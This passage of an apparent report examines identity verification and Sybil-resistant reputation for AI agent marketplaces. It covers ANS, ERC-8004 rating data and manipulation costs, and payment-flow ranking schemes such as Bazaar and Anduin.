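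VeryAI, another vendor, identifies agents' owners by their palms. According to Biometric Update's *VeryAI leverages palm biometrics to bind AI agents to users*, the user scans a code from the agent, reviews what it may do and confirms with a palm scan. A platform can then check in under two seconds whether a verified human owns the agent. VeryAI claims that this stops Sybil attacks "at the root". Both companies profit if markets make such checks compulsory, and the only evidence for their products is their own claims.

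Most know-your-agent products vet the agents that come to buy. Merchants want them because their fraud filters mistake customers' agents for hostile bots and block real sales. With such a check, the freight provider would learn who sent the importer's agent, but the importer would not learn who is behind the freight provider. The same technology could identify sellers if a market required it.

### The Agent Name Service

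The Agent Name Service (ANS) can identify sellers as well as buyers, and builds on the domain names that websites already use. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes the registration process. The freight provider's operator applies to a registration authority with a domain and a version number for the agent. The authority sets a challenge that only someone who controls the domain can complete, such as adding a particular record to the domain's settings. It then issues a certificate for that version of the agent and enters the registration in a public log, from which nobody can remove entries unnoticed. The operator must register a new version when it changes the agent's software.

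A buyer can therefore see when a provider declares a change, while the domain keeps its reputation across versions. But the log shows only which version the operator declared. A provider can secretly switch to a cheaper model and keep the old version number. Courtney and colleagues leave it to future work to prove which software is actually running.

Control of a domain is also much weaker evidence than a verified legal identity. Courtney and colleagues give the example of a payment agent about to send $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent. An attacker registers a domain that resembles the supplier's and gets a valid website certificate for it, because the most common certificates prove only that someone controls the domain. Basic ANS registration proves little more about the owner, since a link to a legal entity, for example through a standard code called a Legal Entity Identifier, is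 optional. The attacker could apparently register the lookalike domain with ANS too, and the payment agent would be safe only if it required this link or already knew the supplier's real domain.

GoDaddy, which founded ANS and runs a registry for it, gives every agent registered there an "ANS-verified" badge but confirms an organisation's identity only for agents with extended verification. GoDaddy describes itself as the world's largest seller of domain names, so a standard that requires every agent to have a domain suits its business.

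The Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, took over ANS in November 2026. It's FOSS's *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation* reports eleven participating organisations and an early deployment in AGNTCY, whose agent directory can check ANS identities. GoDaddy employees hold three of the five initial seats on the steering committee. The first election must be held within 12 months, after which no company may hold half or more of the seats.

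Promoters of ANS sometimes claim more than this design supports. Sine (2026), GoDaddy's chief strategy and legal officer, writes in *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting* that ANS lets businesses verify whether an agent's software matches its registered version. The April draft by Courtney and colleagues does not provide that proof. Sine also warns that a supplier could quietly buy a procurement agent and make it favour the supplier's products. ANS authorities watch for changes in who controls a domain, but they could miss the sale if the supplier bought the whole company behind the agent, because the domain's registered owner might stay the same.

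### When one cheat can have forty owners

Once agents are bound to verified owners, the freight seller's forty reviewers count as one. The seller could respond by registering forty companies or by paying forty people for the use of their identities. Each reviewer would then have a different verified owner, and the score would rise as before.

How well binding works therefore depends on how much an extra owner costs. Suppose a borrowed identity costs $50. Forty of them cost $2,000, while forty wallets cost almost nothing. Unlike a deposit, this money never comes back to the seller. Spending that much on fake reviews makes little sense for a business that sells rates for one cent each, but it is a small expense for someone who plans to steal $50,000.

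Better checks make this kind of deception harder but don't prevent it. Tomašev and colleagues want the market to establish both human and corporate ownership, which would expose forty companies that declare the same owner, but not forty whose real owner has hired a different person to pose as the owner of each. A palm scan makes it harder for one person to pose as several, but the forty hired people could still each scan their own palm. Shufti lets each business choose how thorough its identity checks are, so "verified" can mean different things in different markets.

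An attacker can also take over other people's agents. Reid and colleagues cite Cui and Du, who studied attacks in which a controlled minority of agents pulls the others towards a false consensus. A hijacked agent has a real, separate owner, so its false reviews would pass an ownership check.

Tomašev and colleagues argue that several layers of defence are strong if they tend to fail for different reasons. In their proposal, however, reputation and exclusion both depend on the identity check, so they can fail together. A cheat that obtains forty verified owners can inflate its score and return after a ban. A bond is less vulnerable to this, because the cheat loses the money whatever name it uses.

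A verified owner can still sell bad data, so a verification badge is not a mark of quality. A registered company with a known director can invent freight rates as easily as the anonymous holder of a crypto wallet can. Courtney and colleagues accept this and leave other services to evaluate audits and past conduct. Verifying identity creates a record that follows the owner from one agent to the next, so a seller cannot escape complaints by changing its agent's name.

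### What a gatekeeper can do, and at what price

A central gatekeeper can bar a cheating provider from selling to any buyer. The importer's agent can check a provider's status in a central directory before each purchase. This is harder in a decentralised system, because an issuer has no reliable way to tell everyone who might accept a credential that it is no longer valid. Reid and colleagues note that decentralised systems make credentials expire quickly instead, which suits long-running agents poorly.

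Verifying owners also makes it possible to sue them. An importer that loses a $2,000 prepayment would have the owner's name and perhaps an address, and the market's operator could pursue the owner for breaking its terms. Suing helps little if the owner is abroad or is a company with no assets, and nobody will go to court over a one-cent rate. For small purchases, the deterrent has to be exclusion from the market and the loss of a bond.

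These powers require the gatekeeper to collect information about people. The Paypers' *Sardine launches Know Your Human protocol for AI agents* describes a scheme that can give merchants the device identifier, IP address, email address and phone number of the person behind a shopping agent. Merchants can use this data to contest disputed payments, but also to recognise customers who might have preferred to reveal less. Friedman and Resnick's blind signatures would protect privacy better, but the intermediary would never see the name it certifies, so it could not tell a defrauded buyer whom to sue.

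Identity requirements also make markets harder to enter. A hobbyist who runs an honest agent at home may lack the documents or certificates that a company routinely obtains. One alternative is to ask for proof only when a request is risky enough. The Paypers' *SEON expands Know Your Agent tools for AI agents* describes a system that approves low-risk requests based on signals such as device data, behaviour and, where available, a signature from the agent's provider. A bank could let an agent check a balance without proof of identity, but require it for an unusually large withdrawal. This spares honest users some paperwork but requires more monitoring.

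The gatekeeper can also use its position against competitors. According to Proof, which sells identity checks for agents, Amazon blocked Meta's assistant Muse from its marketplace in autumn 2026. Proof presents this as evidence that businesses need its product, but it is also an example of a marketplace deciding which companies' agents its customers may use.

Some planned systems could extend that power across many websites. The Paypers' *Experian launches Agent Trust for agentic commerce* describes a framework, still in development, in which the credit bureau Experian links agents to verified consumers and keeps a registry of trust scores. Visa's protocol lets merchants check an agent's authority, and Cloudflare, which handles about 20% of internet traffic, enforces the checks. If many sites adopt the system, an agent with a low score could lose access to all of them, even if the score is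 wrong.

Tomašev and colleagues recognise that whoever takes control of the market's central infrastructure could disable its safeguards or turn them against others. Where token holders vote on the rules, a party may be able to buy that control. Tomašev and colleagues call for ways to hold the people in charge accountable, but do not design them. Their proposals against monopoly address agents and owners that gain too much power within the market, and would not by themselves restrain its operator.

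ANS partly addresses this by allowing any organisation to run a registration authority, so that no single issuer has sole control. But competing issuers make Sybil attacks easier, because a cheat could obtain one identity from each of ten issuers, or go to the one with the weakest checks. To prevent this, the issuers would have to compare ownership records, and someone would have to control access to them.

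## ERC-8004: a public agent registry and its fake reviews

ERC-8004, the proposed Ethereum standard, lets anyone list an agent in its registries on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, and lets almost anyone rate one. It has no gatekeeper verifying every owner, which can keep cheats out of a market but can also keep out competitors. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed three registries to help agents from different organisations deal with each other without prior trust. The Identity Registry lists agents, the Reputation Registry collects feedback about them, and the Validation Registry is meant to record independent checks of their work. According to *AgentValve*, the standard's contracts have been live on Ethereum since January 2026.

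### From registration to the first rating

Suppose the operator of the freight provider with the real feed wants buyers to find it. The operator sends a request to the Identity Registry and pays the gas. The registry's smart contract creates a token, gives it the next free number, say 5120, and assigns it to the operator's wallet. The token follows ERC-721, the usual format for NFTs, tokens that each have their own number and a single owner. The number, the registry's address and the registry's blockchain together identify the agent worldwide.

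The blockchain stores little more than the number, the owner's address, a link and optional details such as the wallet that receives payments. The link leads to a registration file, which the operator can keep off-chain, for example on its own website, or embed in the link itself. The file gives the agent's name, describes its service and lists the addresses where other software can reach it. Some addresses use MCP, a protocol that lets AI models call outside tools, and others use A2A, which lets agents exchange messages and hand over tasks.

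The contract does not check whether any of this is true, so the seller of invented rates can register with the same description. The ERC-8004 text published by Ethereum acknowledges that registration cannot guarantee that an advertised service works or is harmless.

The importer's agent can now find the provider and buy a freight rate. Payment happens outside ERC-8004, over x402 or any other system. The buyer can then rate agent 5120 through the Reputation Registry by submitting a value, the position of its decimal point and up to two tags for what the value measures. The blockchain stores these, so other smart contracts can read them. The buyer may also link to an off-chain file with details such as proof of payment, and add a hash, a short fingerprint that exposes later changes to the file. The buyer can revoke the rating, and anyone can attach a reply, which the provider might do to show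 that it gave a refund.

### Who may leave a rating

In the first draft of *ERC-8004*, a provider that accepted a task had to authorise the buyer to rate the provider, and could not withdraw that permission. One of the designers explained in the proposal's discussion thread that providers would otherwise withdraw permission whenever they expected a bad rating. The later draft kept a signed authorisation and limited scores to whole numbers from 0 to 100.

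The contracts now in use have neither feature. Sample code from Quicknode (2026), a company that runs an online explorer for ERC-8004, rates an agent without the agent's signature. Any wallet can rate an agent except those of its owner and authorised operators.

Authorisation gives some protection against false complaints, because an agent cannot rate a provider that never accepted a task from it. But it doesn't stop the seller of invented rates from authorising its own forty reviewers. Without authorisation, those reviewers can both praise the seller and complain about the honest provider, a weakness that eBay's earliest rules shared.

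### Ratings that come with the token

The designers chose the NFT format so that existing applications could display and transfer agents immediately. A transfer changes the agent's owner but keeps its number and all its ratings. Agent 5120 could collect two hundred good ratings for its freight data, and its operator could then sell the token to someone who has never supplied a correct freight rate. The buyer gets a reputation they didn't earn and can use it for exit fraud at once.

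Some transfers have ordinary explanations, such as a company selling its business or a platform registering agents in bulk and passing them to its users. An account associated with the platform Nookplot registered 6,975 agents on one blockchain and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses. A rule against transfers would block these transfers too.

Since transfers are public, a cautious buyer could ignore any rating given before the most recent transfer. An operator could get around this by selling the private key to its wallet instead of the token. No transfer would then appear on the blockchain, but the purchaser would have to trust the operator not to keep a copy of the key.

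The model behind an agent can also change without a sale. An AI developer pointed out in the *ERC-8004* discussion that the registered identity does not include the model.

### What 173,473 registrations contain

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues collected the identity and feedback records from the start of the registries to 13 May 2026 on Ethereum, BNB Chain and Base, a cheaper network that Coinbase built on top of Ethereum. They also tried to retrieve every agent's registration file.

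| | Ethereum | BNB Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| No link to a registration file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Valid file with a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |

Only about 12,000 of the 173,473 agents, or 7%, have a valid file that lists a service, and the number with a working service may be lower. The paper's abstract describes the services as "live", but the classification behind the percentages requires only that the file list one. An agent whose server had shut down would still count if its file was available.

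An empty registration can be a reserved name, like an unused web domain, but few seem likely to ever be used. Of the agents that started without a link and added one later, more than 90% on Ethereum and BNB Chain did so within a day. On BNB Chain, most agents have a valid file, but operators produced many of these files from templates. A single description, "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent with on-chain reputation", accounts for 49,187 agents, nearly all on that chain.

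On Base, 11,800 of the rated agents had no link to a registration file, so a buyer could not learn from the registry what service the ratings were for. On BNB Chain, 76 wallets wrote all 29,444 ratings, an average of 387 each.

Xiong and colleagues then asked whether an agent's average rating can be trusted when some reviewers are dishonest. They set four conditions: the ratings must measure the same thing on the same scale, a few attackers must not be able to move the average wherever they like, each rating must reflect a real interaction that others can verify, and manipulation must cost more than it earns.

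### Ratings on different scales

The Reputation Registry accepts any number under any tag. These are some of the tags in use:

| Tag | Blockchain | Ratings | Median | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| personality | BNB Chain | 5,309 | 70 | 65 and 95 |
| review | Ethereum | 19 | 4 | 3 and 100 |
| trade | Base | 2,946 | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| miner-vouch | Base | 957 | 1 | 1 and 1 |
| revenues | Base | 732 | 1,661.5 | 50 and 4,971 |
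| identity | Base | 11 | −10 | −10 and 20 |

An average across these tags is meaningless. If agent 5120 has four quality ratings that average 80 and someone records $1,600 of revenue for it, its mean rises to 384. The contract lets a buyer restrict the average to one tag, which solves this case. It doesn't help with the "review" tag, where some reviewers seem to have used a scale of 0 to 5 and others a scale of 0 to 100, so a 4 could be a high rating or a very low one.

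The designers wanted this flexibility. The specification's example tags cover response times, uptime and trading returns as well as ratings, and all of these could help a buyer who knows what they mean. Problems arise when software treats them as one score.

Xiong and colleagues also compared agents that had registered on more than one chain. Among 159 agents with ratings on both BNB Chain and Base, nearly all scored between 90 and 100 on BNB Chain, while their scores on Base ranged from 40 to 100. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Different tags could explain some of this, but a buyer who looked up the same agent on both chains could still form opposite impressions of it.

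### How to move an average

An attacker wants to lift agent 5120, with its four ratings averaging 80, to an average of 90. In general, n ratings with mean m add up to nm. After one more rating v, the mean is (nm + v)/(n + 1). Setting this equal to the target T gives

v = (n + 1)T − nm

For agent 5120, v = 5 × 90 − 4 × 80 = 130. The contract accepts this because it allows values up to 10³⁸ in either direction. The same formula works for lowering a score. If an agent has more honest ratings, the attacker only has to enter a more extreme value. The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring its average to 0.

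No one seems to have used this trick yet. On Base, 764 ratings exceeded 100, but 730 of them were revenue figures, and the others used similar open-ended measures.

Limiting ratings to the range from 0 to 100 would stop a single rating from doing unlimited damage. The attacker would then need k ratings of 100, where

(nm + 100k)/(n + k) = T, so k = n(T − m)/(100 − T)

Agent 5120 needs k = 4 × 10/10 = 4 more ratings of 100, which bring its total to 720 over eight ratings, an average of 90. One wallet can submit all four, because the registry does not limit how often a wallet can rate an agent. One wallet on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times.

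If ratings are capped at 100, a long record offers some protection against manipulation, but lowering an agent's average can take far fewer ratings than raising it. Raising an agent with 1,552 ratings from an average of 80 to 90 would take another 1,552 ratings of 100. Lowering an agent with the same number of ratings from 99.9 to 90 would take only 171 ratings of zero. At the median cost of a rating on Base, raising the first agent's average would cost about $4.19, and lowering the second's would cost about 46 cents.

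### Reviews without evidence of a purchase

Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026) shows an early entry in the Ethereum registry, dated 30 January 2026. The reviewer gave agent 14645 a value of 80 and praised how "they've standardized agent interactions". The comment mentions no task or result, and the record has no tags or proof of payment. The review may be sincere, but a buyer cannot tell whether the reviewer ever used the agent.

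Xiong and colleagues searched the files attached to ratings for two kinds of evidence, a reference to a payment and a reference to a task. They found neither for 98.7% of ratings on Ethereum, 99.3% on Base and 100% on BNB Chain.

Honest buyers might not bother to attach a receipt, so Xiong and colleagues checked whether each reviewer's wallet on Base had ever sent a payment in USDC, a dollar stablecoin, using the method that x402 relies on. They counted a payment to anyone, because the blockchain often does not show which agent a payment was for. Only 6.2% of reviewers had made such a payment, and they had written 5.1% of the ratings.

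This is strong evidence that few ratings on Base followed an x402 purchase from the same wallet. It does not fully establish that the other 94% of reviewers never used the agents they rated. A reviewer that paid from one wallet and posted reviews from another would fail the check, as would one that used a free service or paid on a different blockchain.

### What a false rating costs

The median agent needs only one new maximum rating to reach an average of 90, so the median cost of the attack is the gas for one rating, which is $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Chain and $0.0027 on Base.

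Xiong and colleagues estimated how much money agents on Base had received through x402. Among agents with at least one payment that could only have been theirs, the median was $0.70, which is 259 times the cost of the attack, and the mean was $16.74. The true amount is probably higher for each agent, because the estimate excludes payments into shared wallets and payments through an escrow contract.

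The ratio can mislead because it uses an agent's past income, while a cheat that raises its score gains only the extra sales the score brings. A business with 70 cents of lifetime revenue offers an attacker little. The low cost of false ratings is a serious problem for larger sales. If a buyer would prepay $2,000 to any freight provider with an average rating above 90, an attacker could qualify for that payment by spending a quarter of a cent. Xiong and colleagues did not study whether false ratings had caused anyone to lose money.

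### Reviewers with the same first funder

A new wallet is empty, so someone has to send it some of the blockchain's own currency before it can pay for gas, and that payment is public. If the seller of invented rates sets up forty reviewers, it will probably fund them all from one wallet because that is easiest.

The Sybil test in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* records which address first sent money to each reviewer and groups reviewers whose funding leads back to the same source. If A funds B and B funds C, B and C belong to one group. The test also joins groups across blockchains, so a wallet that funds one reviewer on Base and another on Ethereum links the two.

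| | Ethereum | BNB Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers the test flags | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings by those reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no other ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Without the flagged ratings, 28,425 of the 34,461 rated agents would have no score at all. (The main text of the paper has a slightly different version of the last row, with 15.5%, 72.3% and 89.4%.)

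Different people may control wallets that share a first funder. Many people buy their first cryptocurrency on an exchange such as Coinbase or Binance and withdraw it to their own wallet. The exchange sends these withdrawals from a few large wallets, so thousands of unrelated customers can have the same first funder. An employer might also fund wallets for its staff, or a platform might give each new user enough to cover gas fees.

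Xiong and colleagues exclude smart contracts as funders because they regard them as shared infrastructure, but they keep ordinary wallets, the kind exchanges normally use. Two strangers who withdrew money from the same exchange wallet would therefore appear as one coordinated group, and if the exchange used the same address on several blockchains, the test would link its customers across all of them. The paper never mentions exchanges. Block explorers label many exchange wallets, so someone could remove these wallets and repeat the count.

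Some of the groups are hard to explain this way. On BNB Chain, one wallet funded 20 reviewers that wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of all ratings on the chain. Nearly three quarters of their ratings were exactly 70, and 6,295 appeared within 24 hours. On Ethereum, nine reviewers with a common funder wrote 90 ratings of three agents, and 89% of the ratings were 100.

The most regular pattern is on Base, where an operator used a smart contract to fund 80 wallets. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and all but one then became inactive. At the median fee, the 800 ratings would have cost about $2.16. The test excludes smart contracts as funders, so it would miss this group. It can therefore undercount Sybils as well as overcount them.

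The exchange problem probably matters most on Ethereum. Judging by the percentages, flagged reviewers there wrote about three ratings each, compared with eleven for the others. A throwaway wallet could produce three ratings, but so could an ordinary person trying a few agents. On BNB Chain, flagged reviewers wrote about 630 each, which suggests automation regardless of who funded the wallets.

Ratings with proof of payment raise further doubt about the test, which flagged 713 of the 770 on Base. Xiong and colleagues take this as a sign that such proof is worth little, since the registry never verifies it and a reviewer can enter anything. But they also traced 669 of the payment references, and 668 led to real payments into the escrow contract of Virtuals Protocol, the agent marketplace. At least 611 of the flagged ratings must therefore refer to real payments.

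Cheats may have bought from themselves or copied references to other people's payments. Or the reviewers may have been real customers whose wallets Virtuals or an exchange had funded. The study does not establish which explanation is correct. This matters because proof of payment is one of the remedies it recommends.

The effect of the flagged ratings on scores varied by chain. On Ethereum, they raised an agent's average by a median of 11 points if it also had other ratings, and by 15.9 points if it had a valid file and a declared service as well. Buyers would be most likely to hire those agents, so this looks like an attempt to win business. On BNB Chain, the flagged ratings lowered averages by a median of 9.1 points, and on Base they made almost no difference. Whoever produced the ratings on those two chains may have wanted to create the appearance of activity rather than promote particular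 agents.

### What the designers meant the registry to do

ERC-8004 warns that Sybil attacks can inflate the reputation of fake agents, and its designers never proposed the plain average as a trust signal. They describe their contribution as making feedback public in a common format. They expected other organisations to calculate scores off-chain and work out which reviewers deserve trust.

The contract therefore requires a buyer that asks for an average to list the reviewers to include. The documentation of one software library, Docs.rs' *erc8004 0.4.0*, also states that the list must not be empty. This defence is sound in principle, because Cheng and Friedman's impossibility theorem does not cover a buyer that counts only reviewers it trusts.

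The buyer first needs to know which reviewers to trust. The registry can also list everyone who has rated an agent, so a careless developer can pass that whole list back to the contract and get the unfiltered average. Xiong and colleagues argue that the services the designers expected to rate reviewers do not yet exist, and that any such service would have to start from the same unverified feedback.

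Some services now filter the data. Quicknode calculates its explorer's score only from values between 0 and 100 with approved tags, which excludes revenue figures and extremely large numbers. Forty Sybils that each enter 100 under an approved tag would still pass. Helixa, a reputation service on Base, ignores the raw mean and publishes its own score. Others use the average more directly. HOL's *HCS-25 (Signal): ERC-8004 Feedback Summary (Informative)*, part of another agent standard, collects each agent's average score and number of ratings as a signal. People who see a number several steps later may not see the warning in the original specification.

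### Repairs and what they would leave open

Xiong and colleagues shared their findings with the Ethereum team and included its feedback in their October 2026 revision. They make six recommendations for the standard:

- define one test for whether an agent is live, and hide inactive agents in directories;
- give each tag a unit, a range and a direction, and have the contract enforce the range;
- replace the plain mean with a summary that limits the influence of extreme values and repeated ratings;
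- require each rating to refer to a verifiable payment or task, or at least label those that do not;
- make influence over a score more expensive as more money depends on it;
- limit the combined influence of reviewers that share a funder or a verified owner.

The test for live agents and the rules for tags are mostly routine, and some projects have already made their own versions. The Nuwa project's variant of the contracts, for example, limits feedback to values from 0 to 100.

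Xiong and colleagues suggest a more robust summary, either the median or a mean that drops the highest and lowest values. The median limits the effect of one extreme rating but doesn't prevent the forty reviewers from shifting the result. Suppose agent 5120's four ratings are 78, 79, 81 and 82. One false rating of a million moves their median only from 80 to 81, but four false ratings of 100 move it to 91, slightly further than they move the capped mean.

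That makes the limit on related reviewers more important. If the forty wallets share a funder, they would count as one reviewer. But the limit would depend on the same funding test, so it could also count hundreds of honest exchange customers as one reviewer. Exempting exchanges would fix this, but the seller could then evade the limit by funding each of its forty wallets with a separate withdrawal. Applying the limit per verified owner avoids the problem but brings back the identity checks that ERC-8004 was designed to do without.

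Requiring reviewers to pay the agents they rate would at least exclude those who have bought nothing, but only if the contract checks that the reviewer's own money reached the agent before the rating. Cheats can still pay agents they control. *Anduin* and *AgentValve* both try to make trust based on payments harder to fake.

Requiring reviewers to put up a stake, which they would lose if someone successfully disputed their review, could make it more expensive to influence reputations. Early in the *ERC-8004* discussion, participants had suggested similar additions, including a dispute registry to counter paid Sybil attacks and an incident registry that would require a bond to discourage spam. All of these need someone to decide who is right. Xiong and colleagues have not built or tested their recommendations, and do not settle how such rules would affect new agents.

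### The missing Validation Registry

The Validation Registry could provide evidence that does not depend on customers' opinions. An agent's owner submits a request that names a validator and links to the inputs and outputs of a job. The validator returns a number from 0 to 100. It might rerun the job with its own money at stake, or check a mathematical proof that a particular model produced the output. It could also rely on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed part of a processor that can certify which program it ran. Such a certificate could show that the freight provider's software queried the brokers' feed.

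This registry was not in regular use in spring 2026. Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026), last updated on 26 April, lists it as available only on test networks and pending on all main networks while a working group finishes the rules for TEE certificates. Xiong and colleagues saw no main-network deployment up to 13 May, and their October revision leaves deployed validation registries to future work. Until it launches, buyers must rely on ratings or on checks from outside the standard.

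Even a working Validation Registry would not make every validation trustworthy. The agent's owner chooses the validator, and the seller of invented rates could write a smart contract that returns 100 for every request. Buyers would have to decide which validators to believe, as they now do with reviewers. The designers also leave the validators' incentives and any slashing to other systems.

Developers have started to build systems for checking agents' work, so far on test networks. In the *ERC-8004* discussion, AgentChain's developers describe one in which a worker deposits collateral and anyone can challenge its result. The worker and challenger narrow their disagreement over several rounds to a single computing step, which the contract can check. A job of four billion steps takes 11 rounds. The loser forfeits its deposit. This method suits computations that give the same answer every time.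 It could show that a program ran correctly, but not that the data it received, such as a freight rate, was accurate. The challenge period of 24 to 48 hours is also long for a one-cent purchase.

AgentBond, proposed in the same discussion, would replace opinions with a financial record. Agents deposit a bond before they take on work, and their score depends on completed escrow payments, lost bonds and the outcome of disputes, which a majority of three reviewers decides. Wash trading can fake this record, though the developers say that nobody can fake it because every entry is an on-chain transaction. A cheat that hires itself also produces on-chain transactions, and it never has a dispute.

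## Anduin and AgentValve: basing trust on payments

A cheat loses only the network fees when it pays itself through its own wallets, but it loses the full amount when it pays a business it does not control. Two systems from 2026 build on this difference. Anduin ranks providers that a buyer has never used, and AgentValve limits how much buyers can lose to cheats. Both use maximum flow, which Cheng and Friedman found resists Sybils when each buyer calculates its own scores.

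### How a cut limits false identities

Suppose the importer has done $10 of business with a customs service and $6 with a translation service. The customs service has done $3 of business with a freight provider, and the translation service has done $8 with the same provider. If each sum is the capacity of a pipe, the maximum flow is the most that can travel from the importer to the provider at once without overfilling any pipe. Each route can carry only as much as its narrower pipe, which is $3 through the customs service and $6 through the translation service, so the maximum flow is $9.

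A cut is a set of pipes whose removal leaves no route between the two ends. The two pipes at the importer's end form a cut with a capacity of 16, and the two at the provider's end form one with a capacity of 11. The smallest cut consists of the importer's pipe to the translation service and the provider's pipe to the customs service, with a capacity of 6 + 3 = 9. All flow must cross every cut, so the total can't exceed the capacity of the smallest one. By the max-flow min-cut theorem, the maximum flow always equals that capacity.

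Suppose this provider invents its rates. It registers forty more identities and records $1,000 of trade between each pair of them. All forty are behind the same cut, so any flow to them from the importer still has to cross the same two pipes. The flow to the whole group stays at 9, whichever identity makes the sale. To raise it, the provider would have to do more business with the customs service, which it does not control.

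### The Bazaar marketplace

*Bazaar* (Post, Shah and Mislove, 2011) applied this idea to online marketplaces. One of its examples of the problem is an eBay user who created 260 accounts, faked positive feedback and stole more than $717,000 from over 5,000 people. (Coinbase's directory of x402 services has a similar name but works differently.)

Bazaar links two accounts by the total value of their successful trades. Before a sale, it flags the sale as suspicious if the maximum flow between buyer and seller is less than the price. If the sale goes ahead, Bazaar holds capacity equal to the price along the routes it used. Positive feedback from the buyer releases the hold and adds a direct link worth the price of the sale. Neutral feedback, or none before a deadline, only releases the hold. Negative feedback permanently removes the held capacity. Without the hold, a seller could use the same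 links to take a hundred orders before the first buyer complained.

A group of cheats can therefore steal no more than the value of its successful trade with honest users. Under this rule, the freight seller that supplied a thousand accurate rates at a cent each could steal at most $10, so it could not disappear with a $2,000 prepayment. But Bazaar does not remove the incentive for exit fraud, because a seller that first delivers $2,000 of good data can later steal up to $2,000.

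Post and colleagues tested Bazaar on 90 days of feedback from eBay's British site, covering 8.9 million purchases in five categories. It wrongly flagged between 1.1% and 4.7% of good sales, depending on the category. They estimate that it would have flagged about £165,000 of sales that ended in negative feedback, or 36% of the total.

Both results probably overstate how well Bazaar works. The false-alarm rate covers only users with at least five trades in the period, but a newcomer has no links and would have every purchase flagged. The £165,000 comes from adding up the amount by which each seller's negative feedback exceeded its positive feedback by value, rather than from running Bazaar on each sale. Newcomers can get links from friends who vouch for them, or put down a deposit that the operator keeps if they commit fraud. That deposit is a stake, so this early payment-based system still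 needed staking to admit newcomers with no one to vouch for them.

### How Anduin rates an unfamiliar provider

Bazaar gives a yes or no for one sale, but an agent searching a directory needs to choose among hundreds of providers. *Sybil-Resistant Service Discovery for Agent Economies* (Shi and Joo, 2025) describes an earlier way to rank x402 services. Its algorithm, TraceRank, gives some addresses a starting reputation and passes it on to the addresses they pay, with more weight for larger and more recent payments. A service with a few well-regarded customers can then outrank one with many unknown customers. As with EigenTrust, the ranking depends heavily on who sets the starting reputations.

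Anduin has no such list because it starts from each buyer's own payments. Ramji and colleagues developed it at Circle, which issues USDC, the stablecoin that most x402 payments use. It uses only the payments already on the blockchain and requires no reviews, deposits or identity checks.

In the main tests, Anduin uses payments from the previous 90 days. The providers that the importer has paid are its known providers, and other buyers who have paid at least one of them are its co-users. The candidates are providers that a co-user has paid and the importer has not. Every route to a candidate runs from the importer to a known provider, then to a co-user, then to the candidate. The capacity of each link is the amount the buyer paid the provider. A provider that no co-user has paid gets no rating, and a buyer with no payments gets no recommendations, so new buyers have to start with something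 like a curated list.

Ramji and colleagues explain their three ratings with an example. The importer has paid the customs service $4. A furniture exporter has paid $8 to the customs service and $8 to a freight provider that the importer has never used. A small retailer has paid $1 to the customs service and $1 to the freight provider.

- The max-flow rating is 4, because everything has to pass through the importer's $4 link.
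- The summed rating considers each co-user separately, so the importer's $4 is available in full to both. The exporter contributes 4 and the retailer 1, which makes 5.
- The amplified rating multiplies the importer's $4 by the number of co-users who have paid both the customs service and the freight provider. This gives 8, which the two co-users share. The exporter's payments are large enough to use all of it, so the rating is 8.

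The plain max-flow rating doesn't rank providers well because it often produces ties. It can never exceed what the importer itself has spent, and several candidates often reach that limit. This happened for 78% of the buyers in the tests. The other two ratings separate such candidates by giving a provider credit when several co-users have chosen it.

### Why the attacker has to spend money

Suppose the seller of invented rates wants a high rating from the importer, but no honest buyer has ever paid the seller. Every route to the seller must then pass through a co-user that the seller controls. To turn one of its wallets into a co-user, the seller has to pay one of the importer's known providers, such as the customs service, and it does not get that money back. Payments from the wallet to the seller cost only the fee.

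Let m be the total that the seller's wallets have paid to the importer's known providers. All flow to the seller must cross the links created by these payments. These links form a cut with capacity m, so the max-flow rating cannot exceed m. The summed rating cannot exceed m either, because each wallet contributes at most what it has paid to known providers. The amplified rating enlarges only the links between the importer and its known providers. The links from those providers to the seller's wallets stay the same size and still form a cut with capacity m, so this rating has the same limit.

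If forty wallets pay the customs service 10 cents each, the seller has spent $4 and its rating is at most 4. A rating of 4 would equal the honest freight provider's max-flow rating, but would be lower than its summed rating of 5 and its amplified rating of 8. Splitting the same $4 among four hundred wallets that pay one cent each would not help.

Shopping sites often use a simpler method, collaborative filtering, which here means counting the co-users who have paid a candidate. The honest freight provider has two such co-users, so the seller could outrank it with three wallets that each pay the customs service a cent.

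### How well Anduin predicts, and what first place costs

Ramji and colleagues tested the ratings on their record of 66.1 million x402 payments worth $6.1 million. They calculated ratings from the 90 days up to 21 June 2026 and compared them with the first new provider each buyer paid in the following 30 days. Of 136,646 buyers, only 3,656 bought anything in those 30 days, and 813 tried a new provider that already had at least two customers. The test used these 813 buyers, who had an average of 381 candidate providers each.

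The table shows the share of them whose actual choice was at the top of the list, and how much an attacker would have to spend to reach a given position for all 813.

| Ranking by | Actual choice ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of a top-5 place | Cost of a top-25 place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall usage | 3.7% | $217,539 | $7,350 | $310 |
| Co-users' spending | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 | $0.02 |
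| Number of co-users (collaborative filtering) | 23.2% | $358 | $138 | $50 |
| Anduin, max-flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $2,420 | $898 |
| Anduin, summed | 20.0% | $4,330 | $1,420 | $494 |
| Anduin, amplified | 22.8% | $8,259 | $1,661 | $554 |

The amplified rating is about as accurate as collaborative filtering, and reaching first place costs an attacker 23 times as much. It requires no change to how anyone pays. The advantage shrinks further down the list, where a top-25 place costs only 11 times as much. An agent that reads 25 results and compares their descriptions would be open to an attack costing $554, or about 68 cents per buyer.

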